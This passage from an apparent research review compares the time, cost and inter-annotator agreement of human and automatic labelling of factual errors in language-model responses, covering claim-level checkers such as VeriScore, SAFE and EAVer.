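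The same experiment tested whether highlighting relevant sentences in the story sped up the work. Hand-picked highlights cut the time for the first five clauses to 60.4 seconds but barely changed the overall median, which was 40.4 seconds. Automatic highlights raised the overall median to 48.2 seconds. Accuracy was 92% or 93% in every condition. Once annotators knew the story, they apparently had little trouble finding the relevant passage.

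Partial annotation also affects training and scoring differently. A training method that rewards individual sentences can learn from the judged ones and ignore the rest. Judging a whole response correct or incorrect from half its clauses is riskier, because if only one clause is false, the annotator will miss it half the time. Krishna and colleagues give a similar warning about summaries with very few errors.

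Cheaper annotators may not save money. On a screening test in which half the clauses contained planted errors, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers were right 62% of the time, not far above guessing. Freelancers with professional writing experience, paid $15 to $20 an hour, scored 90%.

### Supplied evidence and the open web

Judging claims is quick when the evidence is short and already available. In *MUCH*, Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) found that people could label about 350 claims an hour, or one every ten seconds. The questions came with a Wikipedia page containing the answer, and the claims were fragments of short responses, about four per response.

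Judging a whole response can also be quick. In *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*, Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024) gave annotators 274 chatbot answers, each with the two to six arguments it was supposed to present. Five people checked each answer for added or missing arguments. The work took 25 hours at $49 an hour, or 1.1 minutes and $0.89 per judgment. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60 for added arguments, so even this simple check produced a fair amount of disagreement.

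*FActScore* reports that human checking cost $4 per biography. Freelance fact-checkers earned $15 to $25 an hour, so $4 paid for about 10 to 16 minutes. The biographies contained 26 to 41 claims on average, depending on the model, which works out at roughly 17 to 28 seconds per claim. Two choices helped save time: a language model drafted the list of claims for people to revise, and each fact-checker received three biographies of the same person, so they could use the same reading to check all three.

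The checkers also could consult only English Wikipedia, which saved time but led to some misleading labels. When the authors searched the wider web for 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia didn't support, they found support for three. A model trained on such labels would learn to avoid some true statements.

Checking claims against several web pages took at least six times as long per claim in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) as in *FActScore*. Three professional annotators judged 1,952 claims from Japanese chatbot answers about topics that had attracted misinformation. For each claim, they looked through up to ten web pages until they could decide. They recorded a verdict, the claim's importance to the question, a link and a quotation, and marked the smallest wrong span in false claims. The job took 294 hours, or 3 minutes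 and $2.50 per judgment.

An average answer had 11.3 claims, so one annotator needed about 34 minutes, which cost about $28. With three annotators, each answer cost about $85. The final dataset contained 250 false claims. If one annotator could have found them all, each would have taken about 23 minutes and cost about $20, compared with about 11 minutes and $3 per false sentence in Wu and colleagues' study.

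Even these figures probably understate how long open-web checking takes, because software had already run the searches and removed sites that were not on an approved list. The team also left out PDFs because long documents would have taken too long to read. Despite the ten pages, 29% of the claims were labelled "not enough information".

In other recent studies, checking a claim also took minutes, or longer when the material was difficult. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people used AI-assisted tools to check articles based on data. They reached an average of six verdicts in 24.3 minutes, or about 4 minutes each, including the time spent reading the article. *DeepFact* (2026) examined long AI-written research reports, which can contain hundreds of checkable statements. In a pilot, checking a single difficult claim could take hours, and annotation time rose sharply when a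 claim was even slightly outside the annotator's speciality.

*FactReview* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much of this time an annotator could save with someone else's help. Graduate students reviewing scientific papers took 95.6 minutes and found 5.6 known issues per paper. With a report that had extracted claims, gathered evidence and proposed judgments, they took 24.8 minutes and found 9.4. Because the report included judgments, the savings may not all come from the evidence, and reviewers who trust such a report may repeat its mistakes.

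When evidence is slow to find, judging a whole response carefully is slow too. An answer with 11 claims takes 33 minutes to check in full at 3 minutes per claim. If one claim is false and its position is random, an annotator who stops at the first error will check six claims on average, which takes 18 minutes. If every claim is true, the annotator has to check all 11, so the verdict takes as long as labelling every claim. A preference based on factual accuracy could require checking two answers. Whole-response labels can be much faster than this, but only if annotators leave some claims unchecked.

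Partial annotation should save more time here than it did with the story summaries. Annotators check each claim against its own web pages, so skipping half the claims avoids almost half the reading.

### Minutes and dollars per response

The table gives the time and cost for one annotator to handle one text. Several entries are calculated from the figures above, and the row for story summaries assumes 20 clauses. A dash means no dollar figure is available.

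| Task | Evidence | Minutes | Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a film review (Zaidan and colleagues) | The review itself | 0.5–1.7 | – |
| Classify it and highlight reasons (Zaidan and colleagues) | The review itself | 1.2–4.1 | – |
| Mark translation errors and severity, then score (Kocmi and colleagues) | Source text | 0.5–0.6 | – |
| Mark translation errors, severity and category (Kocmi and colleagues) | Source text | 0.6–0.8 | – (double hourly wage) |
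| Check a whole answer for added or missing arguments (Chang and colleagues) | Two to six supplied arguments | 1.1 | 0.89 |
| Label about four short claims (Dentan and colleagues) | One Wikipedia page | 0.7 | – |
| Judge 20 clauses of a story summary (Krishna and colleagues) | One story of about 5,200 words | About 20 | About 5 |
| Label 26–41 claims in a biography (*FActScore*) | English Wikipedia | 10–16 | 4 |
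| Label about 11 claims in a chatbot answer (Niwa and colleagues) | Up to ten web pages per claim | 34 | 28 |

The two film-review rows are the most directly comparable, because the same people did both tasks on similar reviews. The two translation rows compare two ways of marking the same texts, but with different annotators who may not have been equally thorough. The last two rows both cover every claim in a model's response, so their minutes per claim are comparable. Their dollar figures are harder to compare because Niwa and colleagues paid an annotation company about $50 per hour worked, at least twice what the *FActScore* freelancers earned. The other rows differ too much in length and evidence to show the relative costs of different kinds of label. The gap between $0.89 for a whole-answer check and $28 for claim labels mostly reflects how much evidence the annotators had to read.

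## Repeated annotation: how far people agree on errors and their boundaries

Paying $28 instead of $0.89 to have an answer checked makes sense only if another annotator would produce much the same labels. Several teams have tested this by giving the same text to two or more people. The annotators often agreed only moderately on whether a response contained an error, and they agreed less on where each error began and ended. Whole-response labels are therefore a less reliable baseline than they may seem.

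### Is there an error in the response?

CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, had three annotators mark errors in each response from Llama-2-13B, a small open model. The model summarised news stories, replied in conversations using a supplied fact, or described restaurants from a list of attributes. The annotators marked the smallest spans that would have to change to make the response consistent with its source. Before the main round, the researchers ran a pilot with 17 people and revised the guidelines to address the disagreements they found.

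Fleiss' kappa for whether a response contained any error was still only 0.39 for the news summaries, 0.50 for the conversations and 0.55 for the restaurant descriptions. Much of that spread probably comes from differences in how common errors were. In the final labels, 28%, 70% and 54% of the responses contained an error, respectively. If individual annotators marked errors at those rates, two of them agreed about equally often on all three tasks, on roughly 75%, 79% and 78% of responses.

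Mickus and colleagues found similar levels in 20,000 answers to questions about images, each marked by three people. Their agreement coefficient for whether an answer contained an error was 0.41 for randomly chosen model answers, 0.46 for answers that another model had preselected by likely error type, and 0.57 for answers in which a human writer had planted a mistake. This coefficient sets chance agreement at 50%, so the values correspond to two annotators agreeing about 71%, 73% and 79% of the time. Planted errors are apparently easier to agree on, so datasets built from them may overstate agreement on real model errors.

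In *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), an earlier competition on detecting such errors, five annotators judged whether a reference text supported each model output. Many of their votes were split, which suggests that errors are often not clear-cut, although the organisers note that five people per item is a small sample. Chang and colleagues' annotators agreed more on whether a chatbot had left out a supplied argument (alpha of 0.73) than on whether it had added one (0.60).

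*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest agreement between people working independently. Two annotators marked each of nearly 18,000 responses generated from supplied passages or business data, and they agreed on whether the response contained an error in 91.8% of cases. With errors in 43% of responses, that is a kappa of roughly 0.8. The annotators had degrees in English, communications or related fields, the sources averaged 381 words, and six responses to the same source appeared on one page, so annotators didn't have to learn a new source for each response. Any of these might explain why agreement was higher than in the other studies.

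### Which sentence or claim is wrong?

Judging smaller units does not necessarily reduce agreement. Wu and colleagues' annotators agreed on 92% of sentences. *ragR* (2026) is a software package for testing systems that answer from retrieved documents. Its two annotators judged whether the evidence supported individual statements. Their raw agreement was at least 95% in every experiment, and kappa was mostly between 0.60 and 0.88. In one experiment, kappa was 0 because one annotator accepted all 30 statements and the other rejected one.

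Agreement on sentences in summaries has been much lower. *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2024) collected published figures for several datasets. The last column below is calculated from their label counts, which combine the two kinds of text in each dataset.

| Text summarised | Annotators | Cohen's kappa | Sentences with an error in the final data |
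|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday conversations and meetings | Pairs of students | 0.49 | 40% |
| Interviews | Two linguists | 0.42 | 20% |
| Council meetings | Two linguists | 0.34 | 20% |
| US bills | Two attorneys | 0.17 | 5% |
| Medical papers | Two doctors | 0.11 | 5% |

The attorneys and doctors agreed least, but they also had the fewest errors to find, which lowers kappa. Their low scores still reflect a serious problem. Oh and colleagues kept only the sentences on which both specialists agreed, and 5% of those were errors. If each specialist marked about as many errors as the other, a kappa of about 0.14 implies that they disagreed on roughly a fifth of all sentences and agreed on an error in only about 4%.

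Annotators can agree less often on whether a response contains an error than on whether each sentence does. Suppose two annotators each mark 10 sentences in 100 as false and agree on 92 of the 100, for a kappa of 0.56. If responses have ten sentences and the errors and disagreements are spread at random, the two will agree on whether a response contains an error only 75% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. When the other nine sentences are clean, disagreeing about one sentence means disagreeing about the whole response. The rule that one false claim makes a response incorrect therefore becomes harder to apply consistently as responses get longer, at least until errors are so common that almost every response has one.

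### What type of error is it?

Agreement usually falls when annotators have to classify borderline cases. For *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), 11 annotators, most of them specialists in detecting factual errors, marked summaries by ten models. The team chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed, so these were harder than average. Two or three people marked the spans in each summary and labelled them "unwanted", "benign" (unsupported by the source but acceptable, such as common knowledge) or "questionable". Each person's label for the whole summary was the worst label they had given to any span in it.

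Krippendorff's alpha was 0.748 for separating error-free summaries from those with unwanted errors. It fell to 0.679 when summaries with only benign additions were counted as error-free, and to 0.58 when "questionable" was added as a third category. These figures measure agreement on whole summaries, although they come from span annotations, and they reflect labels given after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. In the first round, when annotators worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0.

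Mickus and colleagues used five categories, such as invented objects and miscounting. Agreement on the category, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.33 in French to 0.44 in Chinese. Counting only answers that all the annotators considered wrong raised the range to between 0.44 and 0.54, so part of the disagreement about categories was disagreement about whether there was an error. Annotators mainly confused inventing something with misdescribing something that was there, a distinction that doesn't matter for a training method that penalises both equally.

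### Where does the error start and end?

Niu and colleagues report 78.8% consistency for spans, 13 points lower than for whole responses. Neither percentage corrects for chance agreement, and the span figure also depends on how closely two marks had to match to count as consistent.

Mu-SHROOM was a 2025 competition on locating errors in model answers in 14 languages. Its official labels mark the characters that more than half of the annotators highlighted. In *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) annotated the English validation set themselves and compared their marks with the official ones. Their average IoU was 0.43, ranging from 0.37 for the least consistent team member to 0.48 for the most consistent. They suspect that they consulted different evidence and followed different marking rules. The organisers picked answers that seemed to contain errors, so most of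 the difficulty must have been in locating the errors.

The team's best automatic system reached an IoU of 0.57 on the same data, higher than any of the team's members scored. The system had web search results, and the team had tuned its instructions on the official labels. A high IoU therefore partly measures how well someone has learned the marking habits behind those labels, and a person who scores 0.43 may be just as good at recognising false statements.

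In the images study, the average IoU between two annotators ranged from 0.35 to 0.43 across languages. French had the lowest agreement on whether an answer contained an error (0.32, against 0.47 in English) but higher boundary agreement than English (an IoU of 0.39, against 0.35).

Annotators can agree that an answer is wrong and still mark different amounts of text, as one French example shows. A model was asked what the black sheep in a picture was doing, and answered that it was grazing, as its lowered head showed. All three annotators considered the sheep an invention. The first marked four short phrases, including "black sheep" and "grazing", totalling 90 characters. The second marked two longer stretches totalling 111 characters, and the third marked the entire 168-character answer. They agreed that there was an error, what type it was, and that both sentences were wrong, but the IoU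 for each pair was only between 0.54 and 0.66.

### Why annotators mark different words

Some of the disagreement is only about how much text to include. In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed from the Chinese part of Mu-SHROOM that annotators may mark a noun, the full phrase around it or the whole sentence for the same error. In one case the official label covered only the first two characters of the three-character Chinese word for "producer".

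Telling annotators to mark the smallest wrong span does not always help them agree, because a sentence can have more than one. Suppose Ilse Varnholt, the invented botanist, moved to Aarhus in 1908 and to Bergen in 1931, and a model writes that she moved to Bergen in 1908. Changing either the city or the year makes the sentence true. One careful annotator could mark "Bergen" and another "1908", which gives an IoU of 0.

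A false premise can affect several sentences. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model named the wrong film as a director's first and then described the prize that film had won. The second sentence may be true of that film, but it doesn't belong in an answer about the director's actual first film. A participant correcting the answer deleted that sentence. Another person could reasonably leave it unmarked and correct only the title and year.

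Annotators also need to know whether unverifiable statements count as errors. Niu and colleagues told their annotators to mark any claim not found in the supplied text, even if it might be true, and added a separate flag for claims that might be. Mickus and colleagues also counted facts as errors if no one could confirm them from the picture. Without the flag, training on these marks would discourage some true statements, as would training on *FActScore*'s Wikipedia-only labels. Discouraging such statements may be appropriate for a summary but is less so for a chatbot that answers from its own knowledge.

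People disagree partly because they overlook errors, and not only because their marking styles differ. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave professional translators translations with errors already marked and asked them to correct the marks and add any that were missing. The marks came from the translator's own earlier round, a colleague or an automatic system, but the translators didn't know which. The ranges below cover Chinese–English and English–German, and every figure is a percentage of the number of earlier marks.

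| Source of the earlier marks | Kept | Changed | Deleted | New marks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same person | 81–83% | 6–8% | 10–11% | 30–41% |
| A colleague | 62–67% | 12–13% | 21–25% | 55–59% |
| An automatic system | 48% | 23–28% | 25–29% | 174–202% |

When translators returned to their own work, they kept most of their marks, but between a quarter and a third of the marks in their second version were new. If factual annotation is similar, a training method that treats unmarked text as correct would reward many errors that the annotator would have marked on a second reading. Missed errors could be even more common in fact-checking, because a false date can look normal until someone checks it.

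### Why showing earlier marks raises agreement

Bekhouche and colleagues report far higher agreement than the other studies here. Kappa was 0.92 for whether a response contained an error, 0.86 for the error's broad type and 0.80 for its detailed type. For spans, the IoU was 0.83 and the character-level F1 was 0.88. But these figures compare an expert's annotations with a reviewer's corrected version of them. A reviewer who finds a span acceptable leaves it alone, and its IoU is then 1, even if the reviewer would have chosen different boundaries without seeing the expert's.

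The translation study suggests how large this effect can be. Two translators working separately reached a character-level F1 of 0.31 to 0.35. A rough estimate from the table above puts F1 between one translator's marks and a colleague's corrected version of them at 0.53 to 0.58 if only unchanged marks count as matches, and 0.64 to 0.68 if changed ones count too. The comparison is imprecise because these estimates count whole marks instead of characters, but the same professionals appear far more consistent when one edits the other's work.

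Bekhouche and colleagues' material was probably also easier to annotate. Their responses averaged about 30 words, every question had a verified answer, and experts had revised or removed questions that could have more than one answer. Their guidelines also covered common boundary problems, such as how to mark two separate errors or an answer that made no sense. No one has measured how much of the 0.83 these advantages explain.

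Annotators of *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) saw an original text beside a version into which a model had tried to introduce an error, and judged whether the model had succeeded. Kappa ranged from 0.74 in Hindi to 0.83 in English. The comparison showed them where to look, which someone checking an ordinary chatbot answer would not know.

Earlier marks can also mislead reviewers. Riley and colleagues planted false error marks, each covering one or two words that none of three previous annotators had considered wrong. Reviewers left 13% of these marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German, and one reviewer left 79%. Each false mark left unchanged would count as agreement.

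Even so, reviewing improved the labels. Riley and colleagues compared annotations from separate groups of people and found an F1 of 0.31 to 0.35 for first attempts, and 0.36 to 0.39 when both sets had been reviewed in a second pass. Neither group had seen the other's marks, so copying can't explain the increase. Starting from an automatic system's marks also generally brought people closer to these reviewed annotations, and took 2% to 12% less time than starting from nothing.

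### What it costs to resolve disagreements

Converting spans to sentence labels is the easiest remedy, because a program can do it after annotation. It removes the disagreement about "Bergen" and "1908" and most of the disagreement about the sheep, but not the disagreement about errors that one person missed. It also extends the label to true statements in the same sentence. Going from labels to spans is much less reliable. Huang and colleagues tried a method that checked individual facts and then asked a model to find the matching words in the answer. It identified false facts reasonably well, but it marked the wrong words so often that its IoU was only 0.20 to 0.23.

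A majority vote requires at least three annotators. CH-Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled a token as an error if two of the three had marked it. This removes one person's stray marks, but it can also remove a real error. If one annotator marks "Bergen", another marks "1908" and the third marks nothing, two of the three have found an error, but no word has two votes, so the sentence counts as correct. Voting on sentences first would avoid this. A vote can also produce boundaries that nobody chose, as in the sheep answer, where a two-of-three vote would cover 127 characters and match none of the three annotations.

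Voting is simpler for whole responses, but it still multiplies the cost. Chang and colleagues paid for five judgments per answer, which cost about $4.50 instead of $0.89 for one. The majority vote matched the researchers' own labels for 90% of answers on added arguments and 94% on missing arguments. Even three annotators can be expensive when evidence takes a long time to find, as in Niwa and colleagues' study, which cost $85 per answer.

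Soft labels record the share of annotators who marked each character. They need no more annotation than a vote and preserve information about uncertainty. However, a value of one-third could mean that two people missed an error or that one person marked a wider span than the others. In the sheep answer, the opening "Le" ("the") gets one-third because a single annotator marked the entire text. A training method that used these values directly would penalise the model slightly for that word.

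Adjudication takes another person's time but can be limited to difficult cases. Niu and colleagues, who paid annotators $25 an hour, ordered a third review only when two annotations differed considerably. Bao and colleagues had annotators discuss their disagreements and encouraged them to hold their position if they were confident. Discussion can correct oversights, but agreement measured afterwards doesn't show how consistently people would label new text.

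Discarding disputed items takes no extra annotation time but can waste much of the annotation a buyer has already paid for. In the estimate for bills and medical papers, dropping disputed sentences removed about five in six of the sentences that either specialist had marked. The remaining errors are probably the most obvious ones, which a model may need the least help to avoid.

Liu and colleagues asked forty participants to correct answers from the Chinese part of Mu-SHROOM instead of marking the errors. Participants could use Google or GPT-4o, and software recorded what they deleted. They found more errors than the original annotators and agreed more with one another. On average, two participants made the same decision on 79.6% of tokens, without correcting for chance. Participants took about 61 minutes to correct fifteen answers, or four minutes each. The improvement may not come only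 from rewriting, because participants also had better search tools than the original annotators, who used Wikipedia.

### Are finer labels less reliable?

Niu and colleagues' agreement rates, 78.8% on exact boundaries and 91.8% on whether an error exists, suggest that boundaries are the less reliable judgment. For sentence and claim labels, annotators have reached kappas of 0.6 to 0.9 when the statements were short and the evidence was supplied, as good as or better than most of the independent whole-response verdicts. Kappas have fallen below 0.2 when the sources were specialist and errors were rare. The difficulty of the material and the frequency of errors seem to matter more than the size of the unit. Krishna and colleagues' finding that averaged clause judgments varied less than whole-summary ratings is consistent with this.

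Annotators have not agreed more closely on preferences. Sachdeva and colleagues' specialists had an average alpha of 0.36 when choosing the better of two answers, and CH-Wang and colleagues (2025) found a kappa of 0.47. Both studies asked about overall quality. Annotators might agree more if they judged only factual accuracy, since they would not have to weigh it against style or completeness, but neither study tested this.

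One translation project tried both preference judgments and error marking, although it concerned quality in general. Yan, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators*, asked six experts to choose between a human translation and one by GPT-4 for 40 Chinese texts. Two experts agreed 62% of the time on average, a kappa of about 0.2. The team switched to marking errors because the preferences were inconsistent. Kappa for segments then averaged 0.35 across eight tasks, but was only 0.26 for general Chinese–English translation, the closest match to the earlier test. The error annotators also had training rounds and a second pair of experts to revise their work, so the small improvement is weak evidence that marking errors is inherently more consistent.

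Annotators choosing between two responses on factual accuracy would not have to agree on where each error begins and ends, but they would also have to find the errors. If one biography of Varnholt has two false dates and another has one, an annotator who misses one of the false dates in the first biography will see a tie, and an annotator who misses both will choose the first biography, even though it is less accurate.

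## Automatic claim checking: price per response and agreement with people

In Niwa and colleagues' study, having one annotator label the claims in a single chatbot answer cost $28. Software can do a version of this job for between a fraction of a cent and 50 cents, so training methods that score thousands of responses usually rely on it. The price depends mostly on how many searches and model calls the software makes for each claim. The software's labels often match a person's about as well as another person's would, but one widely used checker errs mostly by rejecting claims that its own evidence supports.

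### From a response to a score

VeriScore, the 2024 checker that Chen and colleagues used for their training reward, works in four steps that most other checkers share. First, a model extracts the claims from each sentence of the response and rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. In the biography of Ilse Varnholt, "She died in Oslo" becomes "Ilse Varnholt died in Oslo", because searching for the original sentence would be useless. VeriScore skips opinions, advice and anything else that no source could confirm.

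It then sends each claim to Google as a query. Another model call compares the claim with the search results and labels it supported or unsupported. "Unsupported" covers claims that the results contradict or don't mention.

The last step combines the verdicts into one score. So that a model can't do well just by writing less, VeriScore rewards both precision (the share of claims with support) and the number of supported claims up to a target K, usually the median number of claims in a pool of responses. With S supported claims out of C,

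$$P = \frac{S}{C}, \qquad R = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A response with 20 supported claims out of 30 scores 0.73 if K is 25 and 0.80 if K is 20. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that changing the pool of models used to set K could change the scores of identical responses by more than 0.1.

SAFE, another checker from 2024, also uses a model to judge whether each claim is relevant to the question. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, left this step out of their own checker, BAFE, because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in the responses they examined. Amatya and colleagues found such statements in about two-fifths of the long responses from a smaller model and its trained versions. Asked for a biography of the garden designer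 Diego Suarez, one version wrote that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. VeriScore counted those explanations as supported claims. A relevance filter would remove such padding, but it also makes mistakes. When two people checked the filter in this study, it was correct for 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

### Counting searches and calls

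The cost of checking every claim is roughly

$$\text{cost} = N\,\bigl[x + C\,(q\,s + v)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the number of responses, $x$ the price of extracting the claims from one response, $C$ the number of claims per response, $q$ the number of searches per claim, $s$ the price of a search (including any model call that writes the query) and $v$ the price of the call that gives the verdict. Checking each response as a whole costs $N \times w$, where $w$ is the price of one call that reads the response and its evidence, plus any searches.

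Suppose a developer samples 8 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and each response contains 30 claims. Checking every claim takes 240,000 checks, with 240,000 searches at one per claim or 1.2 million at five. Checking each response as a whole takes 8,000 checks.

Actual pipelines make several calls per claim. In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) counted 14 extraction calls, 23 searches and 23 verdict calls when VeriScore checked an average response of 14 sentences. Those 60 calls took about 100 seconds. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that SAFE needs up to 13 calls for one relevant claim: two to make the claim self-contained and check its relevance, five to write search queries, five to search and one to give a verdict. At that rate, the developer's 240,000 claims would need up to about 3.1 million calls, not counting extraction.

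The price of a call also depends on its length. *CoVer* (2026) introduces a checker of the same name for claims with conflicting evidence and estimates the cost of several methods. Those that made one model call per claim cost $0.0030 to $0.0052 per claim. Four of these methods cost $0.017 to $0.024 per claim when they made an average of 5.34 calls. The CoVer checker also averaged 5.34 calls but cost only $0.0059 per claim, because its calls were much shorter. Excluding searches, checking 240,000 claims would cost $720–$1,250 with the one-call methods, about $1,400 with CoVer and $4,000–$5,600 with the four longer versions.

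For the same reason, checking a whole response costs more than checking a single claim. The methods in *CoVer* that make one call per claim read roughly 600 tokens each time, or 12,000 for a response with 20 claims. VeriFastScore, a faster version of VeriScore, reads a response of that size and all its evidence in one call instead of 20, but that call takes about 4,000 tokens, so the token count falls only to a third.

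### Measured prices

Wei, Yang and colleagues introduced SAFE in *Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models* (2024) and compared it with the human labels collected for *FActScore*. SAFE cost $0.19 per response, and the human labels cost $4. The two agreed on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers reviewed 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76. Part of its advantage probably came from searching the web, which the human checkers were not allowed to do.

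Zhao and colleagues reran SAFE and compared it with BAFE and the automatic version of FActScore. BAFE first compares each claim with a Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support the claim, BAFE makes it self-contained and runs one Google search. Three people with full internet access labelled 786 claims from biographies, and the last column below shows how often each checker matched their majority vote.

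| Checker | Evidence | Dollars per response | Minutes per response | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 0.021 | 0.67 | 70.0% |
| BAFE | One Wikipedia page, then one search if needed | 0.067 | 7.17 | 89.3% |
| SAFE | Five searches per claim | 0.493 | 28.70 | 84.5% |

At these prices, 8,000 similar responses would cost about $170 with FActScore, $540 with BAFE and $3,900 with SAFE. SAFE would also need 160 days to check them one after another, so a developer would have to run many checks in parallel.

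The extra searches did not make SAFE more accurate. Zhao and colleagues saw many duplicate results among its five searches, and they think short search snippets often lack context that a Wikipedia page provides. The agreement rates may overstate how well the checkers work. In the study's main experiment, BAFE accepted between 90.5% and 94.5% of the claims in GPT-4o's biographies. If a similar share of the 786 test claims were true, a checker that accepted everything would have matched people about as often as BAFE did.

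### Checking related claims together

Per-claim pipelines often look up the same person or event again for every claim about it. Zheng and colleagues found that 23.5% to 66.5% of the links these pipelines returned were repeats within the same response. Three newer checkers try to avoid this repetition.

VeriFastScore searches once per sentence instead of once per claim, then gives all the results and the whole response to one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. Rajendhran and colleagues trained the model on claim lists and verdicts from VeriScore. It lists every claim with a verdict in a single call. Overall, VeriFastScore is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore, which would cut 100 seconds to about 15.

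VeriFastScore matches VeriScore more closely on overall scores than on individual claims. Of the claims that VeriScore extracted, VeriFastScore gave 66% the same verdict and 17.6% a different one, and it left out 15%. The two tools' scores for whole responses had a correlation of 0.80, and their average scores for different language models had a correlation of 0.94. A developer who needs one score per response can therefore tolerate a less accurate checker than a developer who plans to reward or penalise each claim, because mistakes on separate claims partly cancel out in the overall score.

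*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) leaves most sentences whole. A model identifies the links between the names, places, dates and other entities in a sentence. If the entities form one group without long chains, the checker gives the whole sentence a single verdict. Otherwise it checks each link and runs new searches only for the parts it can't settle. The first sentence of Varnholt's biography would probably count as simple, so the checker would mark it as wrong without showing that the error is the year. That verdict is enough for a training method that uses sentence labels.

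EAVer treats the whole response as one task. It lists the claims, groups those about the same entity and rates its confidence in each claim. If its confidence is high for every claim in a group, it gives its verdicts without searching. Otherwise, it runs a search, writes a short note on the results and uses that note to check all the claims in the group. The model learned this procedure from 1,447 worked examples written by Claude Opus 4.8, which had access to the correct labels.

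Zheng and colleagues tested EAVer and older checkers on FaStFact-Bench, a set of responses whose claims were labelled by people. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, so a checker can't do well just by marking every claim as supported. The search counts below are averages over this benchmark and a second one.

| Checker | Searches per response | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims it accepted |
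|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 65.6% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.6 | 47.4% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9 | 50.3% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one call | 0 | 72.2 | 42.1% |
| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | 3.1 | 74.1 | 35.9% |

EAVer scored highest with a fifth of the searches VeriFastScore used. Claude Opus 4.8's result may matter more for the price of claim labels, because a strong model labelled all the claims in one call, without searching, and still outperformed the pipelines that searched for every claim.

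The checkers were scored on partly different claims, which weakens the comparison. A verdict counted only if the checker's claim closely matched the wording of one in the human list, and the older pipelines split responses differently from the human annotators. FActScore's claim lists had an F1 of only 31 against the human lists, compared with 74 for EAVer's. Even the best checker accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims, and a training method using its verdicts would reward those errors.

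EAVer's confidence is also an imperfect guide to when a search is necessary. On the second benchmark, its verdicts were correct for 85% of high-confidence claims, 67% of medium-confidence claims and 80% of low-confidence claims. The researchers suggest that medium-confidence claims often concern familiar subjects, where a broad search returns pages that are easy to misread. Low-confidence claims tend to contain rare names that lead to more specific pages.

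### Judging or marking a text in one call

When the evidence is already in the prompt, a model can mark the errors in a text for less than a cent. *LLMs as Span Annotators* had six models from 2024 and early 2025 mark errors in short texts that other models had written from data about weather, phones and football matches. The six models also marked translation errors, as well as propaganda techniques in news articles. The table shows how well their marks matched people's, from the worst model to the best. F1 here gives partial credit for overlapping spans, and gamma corrects for chance.

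| Task | Human annotators | F1, same category | F1, any category | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts written from data | Crowdworkers who passed a test | 0.18–0.33 | 0.35–0.46 | 0.11–0.27 |
| Translations | Professional translators | 0.16–0.26 | 0.26–0.37 | 0.01–0.13 |
| Propaganda | Experts | 0.05–0.14 | 0.17–0.34 | 0.07–0.20 |

On the texts written from data, the strongest models agreed with a crowdworker about as well as two crowdworkers agreed with each other. On propaganda, which has 18 categories, every model scored below the experts' gamma of 0.31.

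The researchers reviewed 108 model marks and 108 crowdworker marks on the texts written from data, and judged 48% of the model marks and 45% of the crowdworker marks fully correct. Low agreement therefore did not mean that the models were usually wrong when the crowdworkers were right. The model sample included rare error types as often as common ones, so 48% is not an estimate for all the models' marks, but it suggests that qualified crowdworkers are not much more reliable than the models at marking errors.

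Some models marked far too much. The translators found nothing to mark in 66% of the translations, whereas the models left between 6% and 50% unmarked. A training method that penalised every marked span would penalise many acceptable translations if the least selective model did the marking.

Crowdworkers cost $500 per 1,000 texts and took 129 seconds per text. OpenAI's o3-mini, which had the highest F1 on this task when categories had to match, cost $3.60 per 1,000 texts and took 22 seconds per text. Marking 8,000 such texts with o3-mini would cost about $29. Finer labels therefore need not cost more than one label for the whole text, as long as nobody has to search for evidence.

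Models also do well on yes/no verdicts when the evidence is supplied. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) used 640 examples from four existing datasets, each asking whether a text was consistent with a source. GPT-4 matched the original human labels on 73% of them, and the corrected labels on 83% after two experts re-examined the cases in which a group of models disagreed with the original label. The second figure somewhat favours the models, because the experts did not look for errors that the original annotators and the models had both made. The researchers estimate that model labels cost 100 to 1,000 times less than human ones. Crowdworkers with minimal screening barely agreed with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.07.

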